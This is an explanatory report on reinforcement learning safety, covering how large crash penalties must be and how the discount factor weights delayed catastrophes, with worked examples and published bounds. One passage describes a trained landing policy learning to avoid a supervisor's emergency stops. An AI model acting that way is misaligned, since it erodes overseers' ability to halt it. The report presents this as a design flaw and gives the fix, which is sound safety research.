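# Setting rewards and the discount factor so that a reinforcement learning agent avoids catastrophic actions

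## How a reinforcement learning agent ranks its actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Engineers have used the method to make robots walk and to build an exceptionally skilled backgammon program.

Some outcomes, such as a robot falling over or a car hitting a pedestrian, are bad enough that a designer wants the agent to avoid them regardless of what it could gain otherwise. Designers commonly attach a large negative reward, called a penalty, to these failures. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Value Functions* that engineers in practice choose the size of this penalty by rule of thumb. Whether a given size works depends on the arithmetic the agent uses to compare actions.

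### The setting and a running example

Sutton and Barto (2018) lay out the formal problem in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each time step, the agent observes a state and picks an action, then receives a reward and enters a new state. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

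A robot is at a fork between a safe road and a dangerous shortcut. The safe road gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the shortcut gives 2 per step. In version A of the shortcut, the robot cannot leave once it has entered, and it crashes after ten steps. In version B, each step has a chance q of a crash, and the robot can turn back to the safe road after any step it survives. In both versions, a crash ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and the designer subtracts a positive penalty P once.

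### Return, discount factor and effective horizon

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ, which Sutton and Barto call the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones. If the rewards are bounded, any γ below 1 also keeps their discounted sum finite, which is necessary for a task that never ends.

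A constant reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1/(1−γ). This value, called the effective horizon, is also a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks: 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and with a constant reward they supply a little over a third of the return. Massiani and colleagues use a nearly identical measure, a time constant τ with γ = e^(−1/τ), which is about 9.5 steps and 99.5 steps for the same two discount factors. They add that a delayed reward can overcome the discounting if it is large enough, which matters for penalties.

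### Action values and the Bellman equation

To choose between two actions, the agent compares their action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Q* is the action value when the agent acts as well as possible after taking a.

An action's value can differ a good deal from its immediate reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves at random on a small grid, with γ = 0.9, and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a spot near the edge. Another gives a reward of 5 and moves it to a better spot. The first square has a value of only 8.8, because the agent is likely to bump into the edge afterwards, while the second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward.

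The Bellman equation ties these numbers together. In words: the value of an action is the reward expected at this step, plus γ times the value of the best action in the state that comes next. In symbols, with R for the reward, s′ for the next state and a′ for an action available there:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

The E stands for an average over all possible random outcomes. If the agent follows a fixed policy instead of the best one, the maximum becomes an average over the actions that policy would take.

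Each step on the safe road gives a reward of 1 and leaves the robot on the same road with the same prospects, so Q = 1 + γQ and therefore Q = 1/(1−γ). The safe road has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, a tenfold difference that comes from the discount factor alone.

An agent that has the correct Q* can act optimally over the long run without planning ahead. It only has to pick the action with the highest Q* value, because that value already includes future rewards. A penalty can therefore affect such an agent only by changing Q*. A penalty that lowers the value of the shortcut without bringing it below the value of the safe road does not change the robot's behaviour.

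### What the end of an episode is worth

The Bellman equation calculates a state's value using the value of the next state, so the state after the last step must have a value too. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into a terminal state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0, so its value is 0.

Even if the designer sets the crash penalty P to zero, a crash usually changes the agent's return, because it replaces all future rewards with 0. A robot on the safe road would lose a return of 10 at γ = 0.9, or 100 at γ = 0.99. If the designer subtracts 2 from every per-step reward, the safe road gives −1 per step and is worth −10 at γ = 0.9. The robot then does better to end the episode at once, in any way that carries a penalty of less than 10.

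In a task that never ends, the subtraction would not have changed the ranking of actions, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every value. With terminal states, the ranking can change, because their value stays at 0 while all the others shift. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that in episodic tasks, adding one constant to all rewards can change which policy is optimal.

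Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalised this observation as two theorems in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They consider an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly, and define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to a permanent state with reward 0. If all rewards are non-negative and some action has a non-zero value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The proofs are short because certain death has value 0, and no alternative has a lower value in the first case or a higher one in the second. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to make an agent that avoids certain death choose it instead.

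The same effect has caused problems in working systems, most visibly in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that several popular algorithms implicitly gave terminal states a reward of 0, while the rewards they inferred for all other states could take only one sign. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two that isolate the problem. Both have three states, and the agent can either move back and forth between two of them until time runs out or enter the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes does well on one and badly on the other.

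*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reported that agents whose rewards were always positive failed to learn any of a set of simple navigation tasks, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Agents whose rewards were always negative did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways to end an episode, their episodes ended sooner and they succeeded less often than agents that received both positive and negative rewards.

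The effect can be strong even with no penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft while a supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. In one set of runs, they fixed the added reward at zero throughout, which should have left the policy unchanged, but they recorded each stop as a terminal state. The policy learned to avoid the stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The researchers' explanation is that ending early cut the agent off from everything else in its training objective, including the terms that kept it close to the original policy.

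They fix this by recording the stop as a truncation, meaning that the data end there but the agent still counts the reward it estimates would have followed. If e is 1 when a stop occurs and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, the learner's target becomes −e + γV(s′) instead of −e. The effective penalty for a crash therefore depends on both the reward function and how the training code treats the last step.

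Designers also use this mechanism, sometimes without describing it as a safety measure. Standard simulated walking tasks give an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed this bonus from three such tasks before testing their own penalty, because they reasoned that the bonus already encoded the safety objective.

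### Catastrophes, irrecoverable states and the margin

In this report, a catastrophe is an outcome that the designer wants avoided no matter how much task reward the agent could gain. The agent's calculation includes a catastrophe only as a negative number, so the agent will accept a catastrophe if the task reward is large enough to outweigh that number.

Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot shows how easily that happens. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. If a search runs the battery flat, the robot loses 3 points and someone rescues and recharges it. Suppose that a successful search brings in 5 cans on average, waiting brings in 1, each search has a nine in ten chance of leaving the charge level unchanged, and γ = 0.9. Searching on a low battery is then worth about 44.6 and recharging about 42.7, so the optimal policy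 is to search, even though one in ten of these searches runs the battery flat and incurs the penalty.

A catastrophe often happens well after the decision that led to it. A state is irrecoverable if the catastrophe has not yet happened but no sequence of actions can avoid it. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit the pedestrian in front of it but is too close and moving too fast to stop. Massiani and colleagues use a robot that has driven off the edge of a shelf but not yet reached the floor. In version A of the running example, every state on the shortcut is irrecoverable, though the robot still collects 2 per step there, so it can avoid the crash only by its choice at the fork. In version B the robot can still turn back, so no state before the crash is irrecoverable.

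A "catastrophic action" must therefore include any action that leads into an irrecoverable state, as well as one that directly causes a failure. Thomas and colleagues ask the designer to specify only the failures, not the irrecoverable states that lead to them. They assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps. The Bellman equation then propagates the penalty backwards, one step at a time, to the last point at which the agent could have avoided failure.

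The margin is the action value of the best safe action minus that of the catastrophic action, so it is negative when the catastrophic action has the higher value. A related quantity, the action gap, is the value of the best action minus that of the second best, and is never negative. At the robot's fork, which has only two actions, the two quantities are equal whenever the safe road has a higher value than the shortcut. A perfect agent always takes the action with the highest value, so any positive margin is enough for it to avoid the catastrophic action. Real agents work from estimates, and most of them also choose at random some of the time. If an agent's estimates can be off by 1 in either direction, it may well rank an action worth 9.5 above one worth 10. A catastrophic action is therefore clearly unfavourable only when the margin is too large for the agent's errors and randomness to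 overturn.

### Three questions to keep apart

What an optimal policy does depends only on the rewards, the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions, and it can be determined exactly. The theorems about a threshold penalty, above which every optimal policy avoids the catastrophe wherever it can, are exact results of this kind.

A learner may not converge to the optimal policy, even when there is no dispute about what that policy is. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes a case in which adding a constant to every reward left the optimal policy unchanged but made learning with a standard implementation of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, highly ineffective. The shift produced large errors in the value estimates, and because the algorithm applied one size limit to all its updates combined, those errors also shrank the updates to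 the policy. Massiani and colleagues warn that their analysis breaks down for neural networks, because a network's values for safe and unsafe states are not independent of one another. Sutton and Barto consider it an advantage that reinforcement learning puts more effort into situations an agent meets often and less into rare ones, but they note that the backgammon program may play badly in a large fraction of all possible positions. This trade-off is reasonable in backgammon but looks worse when the rare situations are the ones that precede a crash.

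A penalty cannot prevent the first crash of an agent that learns only from its own experience, because the agent receives the penalty after it has crashed. Thomas and colleagues therefore give the agent a model of its environment, so that it can predict some crashes instead of experiencing them. Experience without crashes can also mislead an agent. Martin and colleagues prove that an idealised agent which learns by updating its beliefs grows more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a real risk, because the only event that could correct it is its own death. A robot in training usually gets another episode after a crash, so it can be corrected, but only after it has crashed.

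## How large the penalty must be when disaster is certain to follow

In version A of the running example, a robot that takes the shortcut is certain to crash after ten steps. Nothing is random, so the designer can work out exactly how large a penalty will keep the robot off the shortcut. At γ = 0.9, the ten rewards of 2 are worth

2 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) = 2 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.03

to a robot standing at the fork. The safe road is worth 10, so without a penalty the robot takes the shortcut. The penalty arrives one step after the tenth reward, and discounting shrinks it to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 of its size. The shortcut is therefore worth 13.03 − 0.349P, which falls below 10 once P is greater than about 8.7.

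A penalty of 5 is larger than the shortcut's advantage of 3.03, but the robot still takes the shortcut and crashes, because ten steps of discounting reduce the penalty's effect on the shortcut's value to 1.74.

### A bound that needs only three numbers

Thomas and colleagues generalised this calculation to any deterministic task, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The designer needs to know the highest and lowest reward per step, r_max and r_min, and a number of steps H within which the catastrophe must follow once an action makes it unavoidable. In their formulation, an agent that reaches a catastrophe stays there forever and receives a penalty C at every step.

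The derivation compares the best case for a doomed agent with the worst case for a safe one. A doomed agent can collect at most r_max for H steps, after which it pays C forever:

Q(catastrophic action) ≤ [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

An earlier catastrophe would only lower this figure, because it would replace some of the r_max rewards with −C. An agent that stays safe gets at least r_min at every step, so

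Q(safe action) ≥ r_min / (1 − γ)

The catastrophic action is always worse if the first right-hand side is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

and moving the terms that contain γ^H to one side gives

r_max − r_min < γ^H (r_max + C)

The left side is the most that an agent can give up per step by staying safe. The right side is what the catastrophe costs it per step, discounted for the delay: it loses the r_max it could have gone on earning and pays C as well. Dividing by γ^H and subtracting r_max gives the threshold:

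C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The lost rewards alone can be enough to make the robot avoid the shortcut. If the crash came after six steps instead of ten, the shortcut would be worth only 9.37, and no penalty would be needed.

A penalty of C at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of P = C/(1 − γ). For version A, r_max = 2, r_min = 1 and H = 10, so C must exceed 0.868 and P must exceed 8.7. This matches the earlier figure because version A is the worst case in every respect: the shortcut always gives the maximum reward, the safe road always gives the minimum, and the crash takes the full H steps to happen.

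An easy mistake with this formula is to compute C and subtract it only once, when the episode ends. The robot's penalty would then be 0.868, a tenth of what is needed, and at γ = 0.99 the penalty would be only a hundredth of what is needed. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in their code by assigning the value −C/(1 − γ) to every catastrophic state.

The other mistake is to start counting H one step too late. In the paper's formal assumption, the count starts at the irrecoverable state, but in the proof it starts at the action that leads into that state. In version A, the first state on the shortcut is nine steps from the crash, and the decision at the fork is ten steps from it. With H = 9, the penalty is 5.8 and the shortcut is still worth about 11.

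In most tasks the bound is higher than necessary because it combines the worst values from different parts of the environment. Suppose the safe road begins with a kerb, so its first step gives a reward of −1 and later steps still give 1. The value of the safe road is then 8, and the exact threshold rises to 14.4. The bound rises to 66 because it uses −1 as the reward for every step of the safe road. A long dead end elsewhere can also raise the bound. If another route gave a reward of only 1 per step and led to a crash after twenty steps, the robot would never prefer it to the original safe road, but H would become 20 and the bound for version A would rise from 8.7 to 62.

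### When a sufficient penalty exists

Massiani and colleagues asked when a finite penalty is enough. Their answer uses the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Every state outside the kernel is either a failure or irrecoverable. In version A, the kernel consists of the fork and the safe road, and the whole shortcut lies outside it. A policy is safe if it never leaves the kernel after starting inside it.

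Their theorem also concerns deterministic environments. If there is a number of steps T_f within which every trajectory that starts outside the kernel fails, then there is a finite penalty p* above which every optimal policy is safe. Each of these policies is also optimal among the safe ones, so the penalty costs no task reward beyond what safety itself requires. When time moves in steps, their value for p* is

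p* = [ R_U × (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f)

- R_U is the highest reward in any state outside the kernel. The first term is therefore the most an agent can collect on its way to failure.
- R_out is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that does. Their difference limits how much more the agent can earn on the step that takes it out of the kernel.
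- V_min is the value of the worst state in the kernel, for an agent that does as well as it safely can from there.
- Dividing by γ^(T_f) makes up for the discounting of a penalty that arrives T_f steps later.

This formula counts T_f from the first state outside the kernel, so T_f = 9 in version A. It gives 10.7, which is 2 more than necessary, because it allows for one last reward of 2 in the failing state. With the kerb added, though, it is much closer to the exact threshold than the simpler bound.

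| Task at γ = 0.9 | Exact threshold | Bound of Thomas and colleagues | Bound of Massiani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 8.7 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| Version A with a kerb on the safe road | 14.4 | 66.0 | 21.6 |

The improvement comes from using V_min, the actual value of the worst safe state (8 with the kerb), instead of the value of the lowest reward repeated forever (−10). However, a designer who knows V_min has already solved the safe version of the task. Massiani and colleagues accept that the inputs to their formula are often hard to obtain, and present it mainly as a guide to what raises or lowers the threshold.

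The theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty. A safe policy never incurs it, so raising it lowers only the values outside the kernel. The robot's safe road is worth 10 whether P is 9 or 9 million. The theorem covers exact optimal policies in deterministic environments. If every route carries some risk of a crash, even the best policy sometimes incurs the penalty, and the size of the penalty can then affect which route is best.

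### Why the time to failure needs a limit

Without a limit on the time to failure, no single penalty may be large enough to deter the agent from every shortcut. Suppose there are many shortcuts like the one in version A, and each gives a reward of 2 per step but leads to a crash after a different number of steps. At γ = 0.9, deterring the agent requires a penalty of about 1,900 if the crash comes after 50 steps, and about 376,000 if it comes after 100. If there is no limit on how long the shortcuts can be, then for any penalty, some shortcut is long enough to be worth taking.

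Massiani and colleagues show the same growth in continuous time with their shelf robot. The robot gets −1 per unit of time on the shelf and +1 while falling, so it earns more by driving off the edge. In this example their bound is the exact threshold. With a discounting time constant of 1, a shelf of length 1 and a robot speed of 0.2, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, 13.7 for two units and 39 for three. The discount factor strongly affects this growth.

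In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, there is always a limit to how many steps a doomed trajectory can last before the agent fails. The trajectory cannot visit the same state twice, because the agent could then repeat that loop forever and never fail.

The assumption less clearly holds in continuous models with smooth dynamics, which engineers use for most robots. Massiani and colleagues discuss a standard model of walking, the linear inverted pendulum, in which a walker that is certain to fall can take infinitely many steps to do so. They regard this as a flaw in the model near the edge of the kernel. Numerical studies of this model and similar ones suggest that a walker that can avoid falling can also come to a stop within two steps. Massiani and colleagues propose keeping the assumption and correcting the model near failure, for instance by adding abrupt changes to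 its dynamics.

That seems reasonable for a real robot, which falls over promptly. But many robots learn in simulation, and an agent trained there learns from how long failure takes in the simulator. A designer who measures H on the hardware could set the penalty too low for a simulator where a doomed robot takes longer to fail.

### Rewards that raise the threshold

The formula also shows which task rewards make a large penalty necessary. Positive rewards outside the kernel raise the threshold because the agent collects them on its way to failure, and negative rewards inside the kernel raise it because they reduce the return from staying safe. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it do not raise the threshold and can lower it.

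To measure these effects, Massiani and colleagues used a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes into the planet or drifts out of radio range. They computed the value functions directly on a grid, with γ = 0.6, and compared three ways of rewarding the satellite for holding a target orbit:

- A reward of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else needed only a penalty above zero. The satellite could reach the target from every state in the kernel and from none outside it, so success already required avoiding failure.
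- A reward of 1 for being near the target distance, whatever the satellite's speed, needed a penalty of 111. This reward also pays a satellite that is passing through the right distance too fast to recover.
- A reward of −1 for high speed, with a further cost for using the thruster, needed a penalty of at least 136.

The second and third reward functions are typical of reward shaping, which adds rewards that guide the agent towards the goal so that it learns faster. Both look reasonable but need a penalty around a hundred times larger than the per-step rewards. The low discount factor is part of the reason, since at γ = 0.6 the agent gives little weight to rewards more than two or three steps ahead. A designer who cannot raise the penalty any further can instead remove any shaping rewards that the agent could collect in an irrecoverable state.

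The designer rarely knows which states are in the kernel, but can find out by setting all task rewards to zero and keeping only the penalty, which can be any positive size. The optimal value is then 0 in every state in the kernel, where failure is avoidable, and negative in all other states.

Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalising the earlier of two failures when one leads to the other. The penalty then comes sooner and is discounted less, so a smaller one is enough.

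### Putting the computed penalty to the test

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into a learning algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). The algorithm trains a set of neural networks to predict how the environment responds to actions. After each episode, it refits these networks, updates r_min and r_max from the observed rewards and recalculates C. It then uses the networks to simulate H steps ahead from states the agent has visited, and trains the agent on a mixture of real and simulated data.

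The researchers also proved a safety result for agents with an imperfect model. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must judge each action by the worst state in the set. If some action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ) on this pessimistic estimate, the agent's preferred action is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold. The proof does not cover the algorithm they ran, which averages over the predictions instead of taking the worst because this worked better in practice.

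The experiments used a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged "cheetah", four-legged "ant" and humanoid. All four earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended in failure if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the formula gives a one-off penalty of roughly ten times the largest reward if the lowest reward is zero, and more if some rewards are negative.

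Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with four safe-learning methods that don't model the environment: Recovery RL, Lagrangian relaxation, SQRL and RCPO. Averaged over five runs per task, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns with far fewer failures. Some of that advantage must come from SMBPO's model. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they also ran SMBPO with the penalty C set to 0, and it learned about as efficiently but failed more often. In a separate test with fixed values of C, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning.

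These results support using a computed penalty, but they do not show that the formula gives the right one. The algorithm estimates r_min and r_max from experience, so its penalty may be too small until the agent has encountered the extreme rewards. H is also a guess. The researchers tried 5 and 10 and kept 10 because it worked slightly better.

### Later ways of setting the penalty

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, derived a penalty from the length of the safe detour. Their agents receive a small penalty for every step and a multiple of that penalty for crossing a forbidden region. If the multiple is at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour the agent could need, going around always brings a smaller total penalty than cutting through. A designer can often estimate a detour's length from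 a map, which makes this rule easier to apply than one based on value functions. The proof assumes deterministic environments and undiscounted returns. Leahy and colleagues add that a smaller multiple often works in practice and speeds up learning.

Many current algorithms also reward the agent for acting randomly. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm underlying SMBPO, adds a bonus, scaled by a temperature α, for the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The optimal policy under this objective gives every action some probability, including the catastrophic ones, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, proved two weaker guarantees. With a large enough penalty, the designer can make each action that leaves the kernel as unlikely as they choose. Once the penalty exceeds a finite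 threshold, the policy's most probable action is also always safe, so the designer can train with randomness and then deploy a policy that always takes the most probable action.

If the robot has no other choices to make after the fork, an entropy-regularised policy takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(m/α)), where m is the margin and α is the temperature. At a penalty of P = 8.7, the margin is almost zero and the robot crashes in about half of its episodes. Reducing crashes to one episode in a thousand takes a penalty of about 28.5 at α = 1 and about 108 at α = 5. In a small grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues likewise found that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty. When the penalty was large enough, though, policies trained at higher temperatures kept further from danger and coped better with disturbances to their actions.

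Other researchers adjust the penalty during training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a cost that takes effect as the policy approaches a safety limit, because correcting the policy only after violations can make it oscillate and overshoot. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism and proposes a penalty that adapts during training. Both methods enforce a limit on a measured safety cost, so they do not calculate how large a one-off penalty for a crash must be.

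### What goes wrong far above the threshold

Even if larger penalties never harm the optimal policy, they can make a trained agent less accurate at its task. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained SAC with a low and a high penalty on two tasks in which the ideal path leaves the safe area. In the first, a simulated vehicle had to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side of the centre while staying within 1.8 metres of it. Raising the penalty increased the share of safe episodes from 1.8% to 100%, but it also increased the typical sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres.

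Yun and colleagues' own method, which corrects each action using an exact model of the vehicle, was also safe in every episode and had an error of 0.53 metres, so safety alone did not require so large an error. In the second task, a quadrotor had to fly a loop under a ceiling. The high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9%, while the position error rose only from 1.00 to 1.14 metres. The researchers' method had an error of 0.59 metres on this task, so most of the agent's extra error was present even at the low penalty. The first task is therefore better evidence that a high penalty makes an agent too cautious, although two penalty sizes are too few to show where the excess caution began.

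These results do not contradict the theorem, which describes only the optimal policy. An agent that is still exploring near a boundary crosses it by accident and receives the full penalty each time, so it can learn to avoid the whole area, including the part that is safe and rewarding. A large penalty can also make a neural network's value estimates too inaccurate to choose between safe routes. At P = 1,000, the shortcut in version A is worth about −336. A 1% error in that value, about 3.4, is harmless at the fork, but if the network makes errors of that size elsewhere, it cannot reliably rank a safe route worth 10 above one worth 9. Very large rewards also cause numerical problems during training.

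*CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, lists two drawbacks of large penalty coefficients: noisier policy updates and overly conservative behaviour. It also notes that the shape of the penalty determines whether a finite coefficient can prevent violations entirely. Suppose that exceeding a limit by g earns the agent bg in extra reward. If the penalty is ρg², the agent does best by exceeding the limit by b/(2ρ), which is positive however large ρ is. If the penalty is ρg, any ρ above b removes the incentive to exceed the limit. A fixed penalty for a crash avoids the problem with the squared penalty, because the agent cannot make the fixed penalty negligible by crashing only slightly.

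How much excess penalty a learner tolerates also depends on the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a safeguard replaced unsafe actions and the agent received a penalty related to these corrections. On a pendulum task, every penalty factor tested led to stable learning and fewer corrections, while a quadrotor task required one of the higher factors. A low factor worked best on a navigation task where an obstacle was always between the agent and its goal and the most rewarding actions were usually unsafe.

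Massiani and colleagues expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough. The formulas give a designer a starting point, but it can be far larger than necessary, as the kerb example showed. When the penalty is introduced may also matter. Leahy and colleagues found that their penalties made it harder for policies to converge, partly because early exploration produced very negative returns, so they introduced the penalties only after the agent had learned to reach its goals. This was workable in simulation, where an agent can enter forbidden regions without doing damage.

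## What the discount factor does to a delayed catastrophe

A designer who cannot make the penalty any larger can often deter the agent by raising the discount factor γ instead. A penalty P that arrives k steps after an action counts as γ^k P when the agent evaluates that action, so each extra step of delay multiplies the penalty's weight by γ. The weight halves in one step at γ = 0.5, in about 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9 and in about 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

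This is why the threshold penalty grows exponentially with the delay. If the shortcut in version A led to a crash after k steps, the robot would stay on the safe road as long as

P > (γ^(−k) − 2) / (1 − γ)

In version A, k = 10, and the threshold falls steeply as γ rises:

| γ | Value of the safe road (equal to the effective horizon) | Value of the shortcut without a penalty | Share of the penalty left after ten steps | Threshold penalty |
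|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.1% | 2,044 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.8% | 111 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8.9 | 10.7% | 36.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.0 | 34.9% | 8.7 |
| 0.93 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 48.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16.1 | 59.9% | none needed |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.1 | 90.4% | none needed |

At γ = 0.5, the shortcut is worth only 2 more than the safe road. The penalty must still exceed 2,044 to cancel that advantage, because ten steps of discounting reduce the penalty to less than a thousandth of its original size.

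When γ is above about 0.933, the lost rewards alone deter the robot, because an endless series of 1s then has a higher discounted value than ten 2s. More generally, if a shortcut gives c times the safe road's reward per step for k steps before the crash, losing the later rewards is enough to deter the robot when γ^k exceeds 1 − 1/c. For a ten-step shortcut with ten times the safe road's reward per step, γ must be above 0.9895. This deterrent works only if the safe road's rewards are positive and the training code treats the crash as a terminal state.

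### Choosing γ from the delay

The delay k starts at the last action that could have prevented the harm, as H does in the previous section. If a task has several possible catastrophes, the one with the longest delay usually determines how high γ must be.

The designer then chooses the share f of the penalty that should still count when the agent acts, and sets γ = f^(1/k). To keep half of the penalty, γ must be 0.933 for a delay of 10 steps, 0.9931 for 100 steps and 0.9993 for 1,000 steps. In each case the effective horizon is about one and a half times the delay. A horizon equal to the delay keeps roughly a third of the penalty, and a horizon ten times as long keeps about nine-tenths.

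A designer can also start from the largest penalty that training can tolerate and solve for γ. If that penalty were 20 in version A, γ would have to be at least about 0.852.

Designers often try several values of γ and keep the one that scores best on the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) tested effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity. Their agents collected 40 rewards scattered around two points on a grid. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and about 32 when they were more spread out, and higher discount factors did better when there were fewer rewards. In another task, which included one large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

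These results suggest matching γ to the distance between rewards, but they provide little evidence about catastrophes. The only hazards in the tasks were lava cells, each with a penalty of 0.1, on a grid where the goal gave a reward of 40. A robot whose rewards lie 16 steps apart may still face a harm that takes 200 steps to arrive. With a horizon of 16 steps, the penalty for that harm would be discounted to about two and a half millionths of its size. The designer therefore has to work out the harm's delay separately.

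The discount factor applies once per step, so its meaning changes whenever the length of a step changes. Suppose each step in version A lasts one second, and an engineer speeds up the controller to ten decisions per second. The engineer also divides each reward by ten, so the robot still earns the same amount per second. The crash is now 100 steps away. If γ stays at 0.9, the effective horizon shrinks from ten seconds to one, and the threshold penalty rises from 8.7 to about 37,600. To prevent this, the engineer must also convert the discount factor:

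γ_new = γ_old^(new step length / old step length)

In this case γ_new = 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.9895, which brings the threshold back to 8.3. The same conversion applies when an engineer lengthens the step, for example by making the agent repeat each action several times. Designers can avoid the problem by fixing a time constant τ in seconds, like the one Massiani and colleagues use, and setting γ = e^(−Δt/τ) for a step of Δt seconds.

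### Why a higher discount factor is not always safer

Raising γ gives more weight to everything that happens later, including rewards that the agent can reach only by accepting a danger. Samiei and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision problem, the deterministic hazard fork. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, so its value at the fork is

Q(right) = 0 + 50γ − 50γ² = 50γ(1 − γ)

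| γ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right branch | 4.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 0 |

The agent chooses the hazardous right branch only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. Below that range, the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily to beat an immediate 10. Above it, the loss of 50 one step after the gain cancels so much of the gain that less than 10 remains. An engineer who raised γ from 0.2 to 0.5 to make the agent more far-sighted would therefore make it choose the hazard. Testing only 0.2 and 0.9 would miss this problem, because the agent avoids the hazard at both values.

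A somewhat larger penalty removes the dangerous range of discount factors. If the penalty is P instead of 50, the safe left branch is better when P > (50γ − 10)/γ². The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 62.5 at γ = 0.4, so any penalty above 62.5 makes the safe branch better at every discount factor.

In some tasks, the lowest discount factor produces the most cautious route. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, studied an agent that had to cross a windy grid. The start and the goal were 20 columns apart on the bottom row, and the rest of that row was a cliff. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and −100 for falling, which sent it back to the start. All other steps gave a reward of 0. After each action, the wind had a 0.5% chance of pushing the agent down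 three rows.

The computed optimal route ran well away from the cliff at γ = 0.5 and became shorter and riskier as γ rose to 0.99.

This happens because the harm comes soon and the reward comes late. An agent within reach of the wind faces an expected loss of 0.5 at each step, and even a low γ barely reduces a loss that is so close. The goal is at least 22 steps away. At γ = 0.5 it is worth only about five millionths of a point from the start, so a detour barely lowers the agent's return. At γ = 0.99 the goal is worth about 8 points, and each extra step reduces that by about 1%. In version A the extra reward comes first and the crash later, so a higher γ makes the robot safer.

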